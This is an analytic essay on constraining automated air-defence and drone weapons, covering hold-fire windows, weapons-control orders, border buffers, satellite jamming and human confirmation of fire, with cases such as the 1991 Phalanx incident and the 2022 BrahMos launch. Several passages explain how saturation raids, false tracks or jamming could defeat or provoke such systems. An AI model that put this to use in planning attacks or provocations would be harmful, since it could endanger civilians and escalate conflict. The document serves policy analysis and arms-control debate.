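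With no delay, five successive shots would almost certainly stop a lone missile. Waiting 72 seconds raises the chance that it gets through by about 4 percentage points. Suppose that the wait would reveal an innocent aircraft half the time, and that shooting one down is as harmful as letting a missile through. Waiting is then better unless the defender is already more than about 93 per cent sure that the track is hostile.

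The full raid of 16 missiles needs all five cycles, so the defence can wait only 12 seconds. That is long enough to get a second radar's track or a repeated transponder signal, but not for an airliner to turn far enough to show that it is harmless.

These limits depend on where the radar first detects the target. If it detects a lone missile at 25 km instead of 30, the budget falls to 92 seconds and the latest safe firing time to 52. A fixed 72-second window would then leave time for only one cycle. The software should therefore calculate each track's deadline from its measured distance and speed instead of counting a fixed number of seconds from detection.

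### Windows that shrink as tracks multiply

A sliding window is long when there are few tracks and shortens as more appear. One simple rule is to keep one shot for each missile plus a spare cycle for the misses. Applied to the example defence, it gives these limits:

| Missiles | Cycles kept | Longest wait | Average leakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 72 s | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2 | 72 s | under 0.1 |
| 8 | 3 | 52 s | 0.1 |
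| 12 | 4 | 32 s | 0.3 |
| 16 | 5 | 12 s | 0.7 |

In the larger raids, waiting one second longer leaves the defender time for only one shot at each missile, and a fifth of the missiles get through.

A sliding window is vulnerable to provocations that resemble a mass attack, because they remove most of the delay. Scrutiny would fall from 72 seconds for one false track to 12 seconds for 16 tracks. Accidents can have the same effect. In the false alarm of November 1979, American displays showed 250 incoming missiles and then 2,200, according to *Launch Under Attack*, a War on the Rocks article by Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

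One remedy is to shorten the window only for tracks that two different kinds of sensor have detected. A provocateur would then have to deceive both sensors many times over to remove the delay. But a real attacker who blinded one sensor would keep the windows long. A minimum window is simpler, but in the full raid, a 20-second minimum would raise the average number of leakers from 0.7 to 3.2.

Another remedy is to fire first at the tracks with the strongest evidence and watch the doubtful ones for longer. This loses no shots, because the defence cannot fire at everything at once. In the full raid, its cycles begin at 12, 32, 52, 72 and 92 seconds. Even if every shot hits, it has no channel free for the last four missiles until the fourth cycle, so it can watch the doubtful tracks for up to another minute.

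The first four shots also help show whether the raid is real. If misses are independent, all four would miss in a real raid only once in 625 times. Four misses are therefore a strong reason to suspect a false picture, and the defence has by then used four interceptors instead of 20.

Shortening hold-fire windows for everything in the sky also puts friendly aircraft at greater risk during a real attack. The three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026 were flying amid attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). No published finding has yet linked their loss to a shortened window.

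### "Hold", "tight" and "free"

Air-defence commanders already use another kind of delay, which ends with an event instead of after a number of seconds. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.8*, a 2016 manual, defines three standing orders:

| Order | What a unit may fire at | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | Only the check for friendly aircraft |
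| Weapons tight | Only targets identified as hostile | A hostile identification |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on orders from above | An order |

Commanders can give different orders for aircraft, helicopters, missiles and drones, or for different parts of the sky, so they can require a delay where useful information is likely to arrive. According to the manual, ballistic missiles have a distinct flight profile and rules for immediate engagement, while the rules for aircraft may allow more time.

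All three orders have an exception for self-defence, which takes precedence over every other rule. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was heading for its radar, so even "weapons hold" would have let the crew fire. A false trigger that looks like an attack on the battery can therefore bypass the strictest order, so a designer needs a separate standard of evidence for self-defence in automatic mode.

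If a unit loses contact with its superiors, its current orders normally stay in force, and any changes already scheduled still take effect. A battery on "weapons free" is therefore still allowed to fire when it can no longer ask anyone about a doubtful track.

Patriot and THAAD, another American missile defence system, also have an order called "engage hold", which stops the automatic mode from engaging one specified target. A hold-fire window is in effect an "engage hold" that the software places on every new track and lifts at the deadline. The similarly named "hold fire" order stops an engagement in an emergency, if possible by diverting or destroying missiles already in flight.

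Coordination adds unintended delays. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) warns that at bases inside the United States, coordinating with local, state and federal agencies could slow the response and make it less effective unless planners prepare for it. If approval took 30 seconds, the window for a lone missile would shrink from 72 seconds to 42, and the defence would already have lost a cycle against the full raid.

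### Waiting before counterfire

Counterfire cannot stop a missile already in flight, so delaying it risks only the chance to hit the launcher. Counterfire can therefore be delayed by at most the time the launcher stays in place minus the time the counterfire shell or missile takes to reach it.

Suppose shells fired back at a launcher take 40 seconds to arrive. If the launcher stays for five minutes, a commander can wait up to 260 seconds and the shells will still arrive before it leaves. If it leaves after 30 seconds, even instant automatic fire lands on empty ground. A two-minute delay makes a difference only if the launcher leaves between 40 and 160 seconds after firing.

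Once the launcher has left, it soon becomes harder to find. At 10 metres per second, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1 square kilometre after one minute and 28 square kilometres after five. The search area is smaller if the launcher keeps to roads, and no search is needed if a drone follows it.

Preparation can recover much of the lost time. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* describes keeping armed aircraft in the air to strike fleeting targets, and sending them to a planned target if no call comes. An aircraft that can strike within two minutes instead of ten gives the person deciding eight more minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01* says operations against missiles are most effective before the enemy launches or disperses them, and commanders can plan such strikes in advance.

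### The BrahMos that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. According to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*, no cruise missile of one nuclear-armed state had landed in another before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements:

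| Pakistani time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | Pakistan's air force detects the missile near Sirsa, 104 km inside India |
| 18:46:45 | The missile crosses the border after turning north-west |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu |

Pakistan thus had about three minutes' warning before the missile crossed the border and another 3 minutes 44 seconds before it crashed. The crash damaged property but injured nobody. Pakistani officials said they had not tried to shoot the missile down because their peacetime measures differ from those for war or escalation.

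This does not prove that Pakistan deliberately held fire. Indian officials disputed Pakistan's account of the flight path and said the missile was launched near Ambala, about 175 km from where Pakistan first detected it. At the speed Pakistan reported, a missile launched from there would have flown undetected for at least three minutes. Christopher Clary, a political scientist, told Bloomberg (*Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike*, 2022) that it was "by no means clear" that Pakistani air-defence radars had observed the missile, and that in any case there would have been very little time to coordinate a response.

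There is better evidence that waiting affected the decision to retaliate. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, Clary cites reports that Pakistan considered retaliating until it found no meaningful damage at the crash site. South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* points out that there were also no accompanying Indian military movements or telltale radio traffic.

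Little of this evidence could have been available during the flight, and none of it came from India. Bloomberg reported that Indian officers shut down their missile systems to prevent further launches but did not use the army hotline. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) notes that India confirmed the accident only after 48 hours. Clary thinks this breached a 1991 agreement to report accidental airspace violations without delay. A hold-fire window that depended on a hotline call would have expired without one.

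An automatic counterstrike would probably also have hit the wrong place. At the military's briefing the next day, a spokesman still said the missile had been launched from near Sirsa, and added that Pakistan would wait for India to explain (Dawn, 2022). According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pakistan still took precautions, grounding all aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly keeping front-line bases on alert until 14 March.

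Delay gave Pakistan time to establish that the missile was unarmed and that no others had followed it. Restraint was also easier because the missile hit nothing important and relations were calm. The U.S. Institute of Peace says the accident could have been catastrophic if it had happened during the 2019 crisis, when the two air forces attacked each other's territory. Waiting could not settle why India had fired. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports that India first blamed a technical malfunction, then dismissed three officers for breaking procedure. A critical opinion piece, The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, says the Indian Air Force later told a court that the missile's combat connectors had been left attached.

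The same track would be harder to dismiss today because India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan in May 2025. They hit many targets, as Pakistan's prime minister acknowledged in The Statesman's *We were prepared to act after prayers but India launched Brahmos*. India's former defence chief said that during the same campaign a drone searching for radars accidentally hit Kirana Hills, a Pakistani nuclear site, according to NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026). The fighting ended without nuclear use, so an accident in a crisis does not always lead to disaster.

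### Launching nuclear missiles under attack

The most developed argument about the disadvantages of delay concerns the 400 American nuclear missiles in silos. Launching under attack means firing them after sensors detect an incoming strike but before the first warhead lands. The alternative is to absorb the strike and then retaliate.

A rough estimate from documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) gives a president about eight minutes to assess a warning and decide whether to launch missiles. In the early 1960s, new warning radars were expected to give 15 minutes' notice, and a 1975 study found that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision to launch. Montoya and Kemp put today's decision time at no more than 20 minutes for land-based Russian missiles, and possibly zero for missiles from a submarine near the American coast.

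Supporters of launching under attack argue that the option deters an attack on the silos. Harold Brown, later defence secretary, wrote in 1970 that it could make such an attack "relatively risky and unattractive", because the attacker might hit only empty silos. Richard Garwin, a government science adviser, also thought it strengthened deterrence. Under a directive signed by President Reagan, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launching under attack, but Soviet planners should remain strongly uncertain about what it would do.

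Opponents of launch on warning emphasised false warnings. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. According to one witness, Robert McNamara said the United States would never launch on warning while he was defence secretary, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough survived an attack. William Odom, a White House adviser, argued in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would strike empty silos.

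McNamara's point implies that the harm from waiting depends on how many missiles survive. Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on American missile silos, running each scenario 10,000 times. They assumed that every Russian warhead worked and that none disrupted another. About 205 American missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles.

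They argue that this would be enough. Under their assumptions, a launch on warning would aim 300 of the 400 missiles at Russian nuclear forces and 100 at everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, they say, the 300 would no longer have meaningful targets, and the 102 surviving missiles could cover the rest. But 12 of the 300 would be aimed at three bomber bases, which would still matter after an attack that used only ballistic missiles. Covering those bases as well would leave the United States about ten missiles short. However, it would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines, which matter far more than this shortfall.

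The simulation counts missiles but leaves out the leaders and communications needed to launch them. A president who doubted that an order could get through after the first explosions would have a stronger reason to launch early. Montoya and Kemp also say that launching early cannot reduce American casualties. That is true of warheads already in flight, but a prompt strike might destroy any missiles Russia had held back.

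The strongest argument against launching under attack is that, if the United States would retaliate against a real attack anyway, the policy makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. Supporters can answer that deterrence depends on what an attacker expects, and that an attacker might hope to destroy the means of retaliation before the United States could use them. That answer becomes weaker as the number of missiles and communications links that would survive an attack increases.

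Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the US quick-launch posture but did not end it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States keeps the ability to launch under attack but does not rely on it for a credible response.

The same reasoning applies to a conventional strike missile that might fire automatically at a launch site. If its owner can move it, shelter it or keep other missiles elsewhere, waiting for confirmation poses little risk to the owner's ability to respond.

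## Limiting where weapons may fire

A geographic limit forbids the weapon to fire into a certain area, however convincing a track there looks. Unlike a hold-fire window, it doesn't depend on new information arriving in time. The limit can greatly weaken the defense against an attack that comes through the forbidden area, but it has no effect on the defense against attacks that never enter it.

### Four limits and what each one checks

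A designer can build a geographic limit into the gun mount, the fire-control system (the computers that aim and fire the weapon) or the munition. A commander can also forbid fire across a border.

| Limit | What it checks | When | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked firing sector on a mount | The direction of the barrel or launcher | Before and during each burst | Other ships or vehicles, because the sector protects only the gun's own platform |
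| No-fire zone in the fire-control system | The target's position; in better designs also the intercept point, flight path and debris area | Before launch, and in flight if the battery can still abort | Anything the radar has placed wrongly |
| Geofence in the munition | The munition's own position | Throughout the flight | Its own navigation errors, and debris after it breaks up |
| Ban on cross-border fire | Whatever the order names: launcher, target, intercept point or debris | Before each launch | Whatever the order leaves out |

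A ban on cross-border fire is only an instruction, so one of the other limits has to enforce it. Its wording also affects how early the defence can fire. If the order forbids firing at targets beyond the border, the defence has to wait until a missile has crossed, but if it forbids only interceptions there, the defence can launch earlier, provided the interceptor will meet the missile on the near side.

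A supplier can also make a launcher unable to fire its longest-range munitions. This restriction is hard to undo in the field, but it limits how far the launcher can fire, not which places it can fire into. A launcher with an 80 km munition cannot hit a city 200 km inside the neighbouring country, but it can still fire across the border from 20 km away.

### The Phalanx incidents of 1991 and 1996

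On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces in Kuwait when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at it. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot the missile down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*.

TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes a false alarm later that day. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned that a missile was probably coming. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to draw missiles away. The chaff drifted down between the battleship and the frigate USS Jarrett, whose Phalanx gun was in automatic mode. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its 20 mm rounds hit the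 Missouri.

To protect the Missouri, the Jarrett's system needed the Missouri's position and had to check the whole line of fire, including the part beyond the target, since rounds that pass through a chaff cloud keep going. A blocked sector on the Jarrett's mount would have protected the Jarrett's own masts but not the Missouri. A no-fire zone checked only against the target's position would also have failed, because the target was the chaff.

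Such a moving no-fire zone blocks little of a gun's field of fire when ships are well apart. Seen side-on from 2 km, a ship 270 metres long with a 100-metre margin at each end blocks about 13 degrees of the horizon. At 500 metres it blocks about 50 degrees, and the gun cannot engage a missile that approaches low over the other ship. To keep both the no-fire zone and full gun coverage, a commander has to keep the ships apart or let another ship's gun cover the gap.

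In June 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, early reports blamed a mechanical failure in the gun, but the cause was human error, so the case is weak evidence against automatic mode. It does show a weakness of blocked sectors. An aircraft and the target behind it can lie in almost the same direction, so blocking fire toward the aircraft also blocks fire at the target. A distance limit would work better if it kept the gun from firing until the aircraft was out of range. Later versions of Phalanx have infrared and optical cameras, which help crews recognise a friendly aircraft by sight.

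### How wide the buffer has to be

A weapon that may fire right up to a border will sometimes send something over it. The designer therefore moves the limit back from the border by a buffer of width

*b* = *e* + *vt* + *s*

where *e* is the position error, *v* is the interceptor's speed, *t* is the delay between an abort order and the interceptor's destruction, and *s* is how far the debris then spreads. With a position error of 100 metres, a delay of 2 seconds at 800 metres per second and a debris spread of 3 km, the buffer is 0.1 + 1.6 + 3 = 4.7 km.

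Adding the three terms assumes that all three take their worst values at the same time and push towards the border. That is reasonable beside an inhabited border, where one heavy fragment can kill someone, but probably too cautious beside empty sea.

Debris accounts for almost two-thirds of the buffer and position error for about 2 per cent. Perfect navigation would shorten the buffer by only 100 metres, while halving the abort delay would shorten it by 800. Debris is also the hardest term to estimate. Without air resistance, a piece flying level at 800 metres per second from a height of 500 metres would travel 8 km before landing. Air slows light fragments quickly but affects a rocket motor's casing much less, so a designer should base the estimate on the heaviest piece that survives in trials.

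When an interceptor flies out to meet a missile, its debris usually falls towards the border, while the missile's debris continues towards the defended site. The buffer protects the neighbouring country from the interceptor's debris, but it does not protect people in the defending country who may be under the missile's debris.

Slower munitions need a smaller buffer. An interceptor drone at 100 metres per second, with the same position error and abort delay but only 300 metres of debris spread, needs a buffer of 600 metres. Using a single buffer for every weapon on a border would therefore delay the slower ones unnecessarily.

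### When satellite navigation fails

A geofence works only while the munition can determine its position. If an enemy jams the satellite signals, the munition can switch to inertial navigation, which estimates its position from the accelerations measured since its last reliable fix. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds.

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, would put the position off by 2 metres after 20 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 km after ten minutes. Jamming would therefore hardly matter to an interceptor that flies for 20 seconds, but it would add 1.8 km to the buffer for an attack drone that flies for ten minutes.

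The buffer should therefore grow with the time since the last reliable position fix. As it grows, the permitted area shrinks from its edges, and once no area is left, the drone has to turn back or become harmless. A camera that recognises landmarks can reset the position error, though not over snow or sea.

False satellite signals are more dangerous than missing ones, because the munition may be kilometres from its calculated position and still report a small error. Software can compare the satellite position with the inertial one and treat a large difference as jamming.

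Somebody has to decide in advance what a munition does when it loses track of its position. If it aborts, an attacker can defeat it with a jammer. If it continues regardless of the boundary, a provocateur can use a jammer to send it over a border. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once someone jams a drone, only the inputs its operators made before launch still count for liability. The boundary is one of those inputs, so the person who draws it may be the last to have any say over where the drone goes.

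A fixed air-defence battery avoids most of this problem. Surveyors can measure its position beforehand, and its radar locates targets relative to the battery without satellite signals. An error of 0.1 degrees in the radar's bearing shifts the measured position of a target 15 km away by only about 26 metres. The border check for interceptors therefore belongs mainly in the ground-based fire-control system, while long-flying drones need it on board.

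### What a border 20 km away costs

Suppose the site in the example raid lies 20 km inside the border and the 16 cruise missiles come from the other side. If the defence may not start an engagement until the missiles cross the buffered line, 15.3 km from the site, it has 53 seconds before they reach the 2 km minimum range. That is enough time for eight shots in two firing cycles, so an average of 9.6 missiles get through, compared with 0.7 without the ban.

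The cost depends heavily on how far the site is from the border.

| Site's distance from the border | Time left | Shots | Average leakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 13 s | 0 | 16 |
| 20 km | 53 s | 8 | 9.6 |
| 25 km | 73 s | 12 | 6.4 |
| 30 km | 93 s | 16 | 3.2 |
| 32 km | 101 s | 20 | 0.7 |

The first row understates the defence, because an interceptor would need only a few seconds to reach targets so close and the defence would get some shots. The last row matters more for policy. More than about 32 km from the border, the ban does not weaken the defence in this raid, so a government can apply it to most of its territory and limit the difficult debate to the few sites near the border.

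Some of the loss could be recovered by applying the rule to the predicted intercept point, rather than to the missiles' position when the defence fires, as in the table. At 800 metres per second, an interceptor needs about 19 seconds to fly 15.3 km, and the missiles cover nearly 5 km in that time. The defence could therefore launch as the missiles crossed the border and still meet them on the buffered line. It would have 72 seconds, enough for three cycles and 12 shots, and 6.4 missiles would get through instead of 9.6. However, the defence would have to rely more on the prediction. A missile that turned away could draw the interceptor towards the border, and the abort command would have to work in that case.

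The ban also leaves time for checks. The radar detects the missiles at 30 km, 59 seconds before they reach the buffered line, and the defence can use those seconds for a second radar track or a repeated transponder signal without losing a shot. A designer who separately estimated how much the ban and a hold-fire window weaken the defence, then added the results, would count the same seconds twice.

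If the drones fly at 50 metres per second, the defence has 266 seconds to fire after they cross the line, enough for 52 shots. A raid of 16 drones would almost never get through. In the larger raid of 60, about 18 drones would get through, compared with three without the ban.

### The refuge beyond the line

A ban on interceptions over a neighbour's territory prevents a false track there from triggering one, whether an accident or a third party produced the track. A provocateur has to bring the false trigger across the border, where more of the defender's sensors can examine it. The ban does not prevent mistakes on the defender's side of the border, such as the shooting down of the Tornado as it came in to land in Kuwait.

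The Il-20 was 22 miles out to sea, beyond the 12 nautical miles that states claim as territorial waters, so a Syrian ban on interceptions outside those waters might have saved its crew. But the ban would also have let Israeli jets release stand-off weapons from over the sea without risk from Syrian missiles.

An attacker who knows about the line can launch from behind it, and can also have slow drones circle on the far side until all of them have arrived and then cross together. This removes the advantage the defence normally has when attackers arrive spread out. A long border with a neutral country also gives the attacker a safe approach route if that country can't or won't stop him.

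Much of the reason for the ban disappears if the neighbour is the attacker, because the war the ban was meant to prevent has already begun. Falling debris still endangers the neighbour's civilians. The ban makes most sense in peacetime and along the borders of countries outside the fighting. Commanders need a way to lift it, but, as with hold-fire windows, a rise in the number of tracks should not be enough on its own to justify doing so.

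A prior agreement with the neighbour can restore most of the protection lost by limiting where the defence may fire. Suppose the agreement lets the defence intercept missiles up to 12 km beyond the border, and the defence keeps the same buffer at the far edge of that strip. The limit then lies 27.3 km from the site, which leaves 101 seconds, enough for all 20 shots. An average of 0.7 missiles get through, the same as with no border.

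For the neighbour to know what it is agreeing to, the text would have to say which objects the defence may engage, at what heights and how far from air routes, and who pays for damage on the ground. The two sides would also need a direct line between their air-defence centres and a quick way for either to suspend the permission. The ban applies again during a suspension, so the defence should rehearse operating both with and without the permission.

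Many neighbours would refuse permission to fire because stray interceptors can kill people, as one probably did at Przewodów in Poland in 2022, and because an attacker may treat the permission as joining the war. A neighbour that refuses might still share its radar tracks. This would give the defence more time to check targets before they reach the line, but it wouldn't allow more shots after they cross it.

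### The Swedish drone test

A geofence in an attack drone serves a different purpose, because the drone searches for targets. In January 2026, at a Swedish test range, a small drone from the arms company BAE Systems detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People set the mission's parameters and started the system, and a pilot on standby did not intervene, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). The drone also relied on a human-drawn map, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026).

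The map is the least documented part of the test. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the software developer's account of a winter trial at Karlskoga in Sweden, does not describe a boundary drawn on a map. It also names a different drone and different target vehicles, so it may concern another flight. But it explains how the software works, and three of the software's features would make a boundary harder to enforce.

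The software gives each detected object a weighted score and pursues the one with the highest. If being outside the boundary only lowered an object's score, a valuable enough target outside could still score highest. The software therefore has to exclude objects outside the boundary before it ranks the rest.

When the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the target's last known position and keeps searching. A vehicle driving towards the boundary could lead the drone across it, so the software has to check the drone's own route as well as the target.

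The trial's engineers also had to deal with drift in the satellite position. They combined many camera images to estimate a target's location to within 1 to 2 metres, and the software places the target and the drone in the same coordinates. If the drone's own position is 50 metres wrong, the target's estimated position is wrong by about the same amount, so the drone can still steer to it accurately. The boundary doesn't shift with this error, so the drone could hit its target even if the target is on the wrong side of the boundary.

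A convincing test of the limit would put the most valuable-looking target just outside the boundary and degrade the satellite signal. Hitting a vehicle well inside the area doesn't show that the limit works.

A boundary on where a weapon may fire doesn't protect people inside it, even when it works perfectly. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago. The drones' maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". In July 2026 a Russian drone programmed to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station failed to clear a building and killed three civilians sheltering nearby. Only a very tight geofence around the petrol station could have prevented those deaths.

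### The United Nations draft and the Review Conference

Governments have discussed such limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

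The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more specific. It listed these measures among those that states should take:

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own
- keep its operation within "a defined perimeter" and restrict its use to military objects
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself

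The draft contained no distances, times or numbers. It also did not specify what must stay inside the perimeter. If only the launcher must, a long-range battery complies wherever its interceptors go. A rule that protected a neighbour would also have to cover the intercept point and the debris. Directive 3000.09's limit on area and time is just as general.

The July draft dropped the December wording that restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained about this in August. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that such objects are much less likely to turn out to be civilian when the weapon strikes. An air defence that fires at missiles would easily satisfy the restriction, but the restriction would not have saved the Tornado, because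 the software had classified it as a missile.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Days later, Austria told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were missing. The December limits are therefore best treated as a draft, not an agreement between governments.

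The final report defines an autonomous weapon as weapons and other components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the components in a network may change from one engagement to the next, so people cannot always say in advance which ones make up the weapon. This complicates limits on where a weapon may fire. A radar in one country could find a target for a launcher in another, and a perimeter around either one would leave out the other.

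A majority at the Review Conference in November wanted to order negotiations on a treaty, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. On 21 November, instead of ordering negotiations, the conference gave the experts two more years (2027 and 2028) to "elaborate" an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

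Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3:30 both were gone. The Swiss president of the conference nevertheless called the result a significant step forward. Designers are therefore unlikely to get binding limits on place, duration or scale from the CCW before the end of 2028, and they may never get any.

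### Agreements between rivals

Two rivals can agree on limits without waiting for 128 states to agree. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that states declare some areas off-limits to autonomous military systems. Contested regions and airliner routes are obvious candidates, because an unplanned encounter there could kill civilians or start a fight.

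A limit on where weapons may fire is easier to check if it keeps the machines themselves out of an area. Radar can show that a drone has entered a forbidden strip, but not whether a battery beside the strip is in automatic mode. Anyone who breaks the rule can also take refuge in the strip, so its width should depend on the distance to the nearest defended site.

Horowitz and Scharre also proposed an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, modelled on the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 for their navies. The 1972 agreement set rules for how ships and aircraft should behave near each other, banned simulated attacks and set up regular meetings to review what had gone wrong. A version for automated weapons could ban imitating an attack to test the other side's defences, and require both sides to report accidents at once.

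The agreement would not bind a third party that tried to provoke the two sides, but they would have a practised way to compare what they had seen. It needs a deadline for reports and a named duty officer on each side, because the 1991 agreement between India and Pakistan did not lead to a prompt report of the BrahMos launch.

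## Requiring human confirmation before escalatory fire

A person or an automated system must still decide whether to fire on each track inside the area where a weapon is allowed to fire. A confirmation rule prevents the weapon from firing until a person agrees, while a veto rule lets it fire unless a person objects.

An alert, well-informed person with enough time would make the same decisions whether the weapon needs their confirmation to fire or fires unless they veto it. The results differ when the person is too slow, distracted or cut off to respond, because the weapon then holds fire under the confirmation rule but shoots under the veto rule. Cutting the link to the person therefore helps an attacker if the weapon requires confirmation, but under a veto rule it helps someone trying to provoke the weapon into firing.

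### Who confirms, and what they see

The crew beside the weapon can answer a confirmation request fastest but may know only what the weapon's own sensors show. A regional command centre may have flight plans and data from other radars, but it needs a working link and may receive requests from many batteries at once. If a centre handles requests one at a time, taking 20 seconds over each, and 12 batteries ask together, the last one waits four minutes for an answer.

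Several people can agree and still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes an engagement he authorised as an American platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same place. His men fired on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. When deciding who must confirm fire, a designer should look first for someone with information the weapon lacks, and only then consider rank.

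According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, interfaces contribute to over-reliance on automation even among highly trained users such as pilots. A screen that shows only "hostile missile" and an approval button gives the operator no evidence for checking that label. A better screen shows the track's height, speed and climb, any disagreement between sensors, and the seconds left before the latest safe firing time. It can also prompt the operator to classify the track before revealing the software's answer, though this takes up some of the remaining time.

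### What one operator can clear

Suppose an operator needs 8 seconds to examine each missile in the example raid and approve firing at it. In 112 seconds, one operator can approve fire at no more than 14 of the 16 missiles. Only the first 11 approvals come in time, because an interceptor needs a 20-second firing cycle and must launch by the 92nd second. The eleventh approval comes at 88 seconds and the twelfth at 96, so the defence never fires at five of the missiles.

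The first fire channel also sits idle for 8 seconds before it gets a target, the second for 16, the third for 24 and the fourth for at least 32. If each approval covers repeat shots at the same missile, about 5.5 missiles get through on average. If every shot needs a new approval, the defence gets only 11 shots and 7.2 missiles get through.

| Arrangement | Average leakers |
|---|---|
| No confirmation | 0.7 |
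| One operator, 8 s per missile | 5.5 |
| Two operators sharing the missiles | 1.7 |
| Four operators sharing the missiles | 0.7 |
| One approval for the whole raid, within 12 s | 0.7 |
| One approval for the whole raid, after 13–32 s | 3.2 |

If four operators divide the tracks without overlap, they let no extra missiles through, because all four channels can start at 8 seconds, within the 12 seconds the defence has to spare. Eight seconds is optimistic, though, because Bertuccelli estimated that verifying and identifying a target takes 10 to 60 seconds. At 10 seconds, a single operator could approve only nine missiles in time.

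Giving the operator a veto keeps the channels busy, but the defence fires at most of the missiles before anyone has examined them. The first four interceptors launch at once. If every shot hits, an operator working at the same pace can examine only seven of the other 12 missiles in time, so the defence fires at nine of the 16 without examination.

Confirmation is much more practical against smaller or slower attacks. With a lone cruise missile, an operator could take 72 seconds to decide and still leave time for two successive shots. One operator could approve fire on 16 slow drones in 128 of the 360 seconds available, and almost none would get through. But with 60 drones, the operator could approve fire on only 42 in time, and the defence would never fire at the other 18. Without confirmation, about three of the 60 would get through.

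### Approving a raid at once, or in advance

The defence loses nothing if a person approves fire on the whole raid within 12 seconds, but the approval then covers any friendly aircraft among the tracks. The operator can reduce that risk by approving only tracks that share a speed, height and direction, and setting the others aside. As with hold-fire windows, the defence can leave four doubtful tracks until last, which gives the operator up to another minute to examine them, and this takes only 32 seconds.

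Commanders can also give approval before any attack begins. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would first work with the system in exercises and simulations, where designers can slow a fast engagement enough for people to think through each decision. They would then sign an order stating what the system may do later, and would be accountable for it.

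Devitt offers a framework and leaves the legal and operational limits to others. For an air defence system, an order could specify the kinds of target, the area, the hours, the evidence required, the maximum number of interceptors and the event that cancels the order. Standing orders such as "weapons tight" already do some of this. Setting these limits in advance lets people deliberate before a missile is on its way, but it requires them to foresee the situation, and a human check is most needed in situations they did not foresee.

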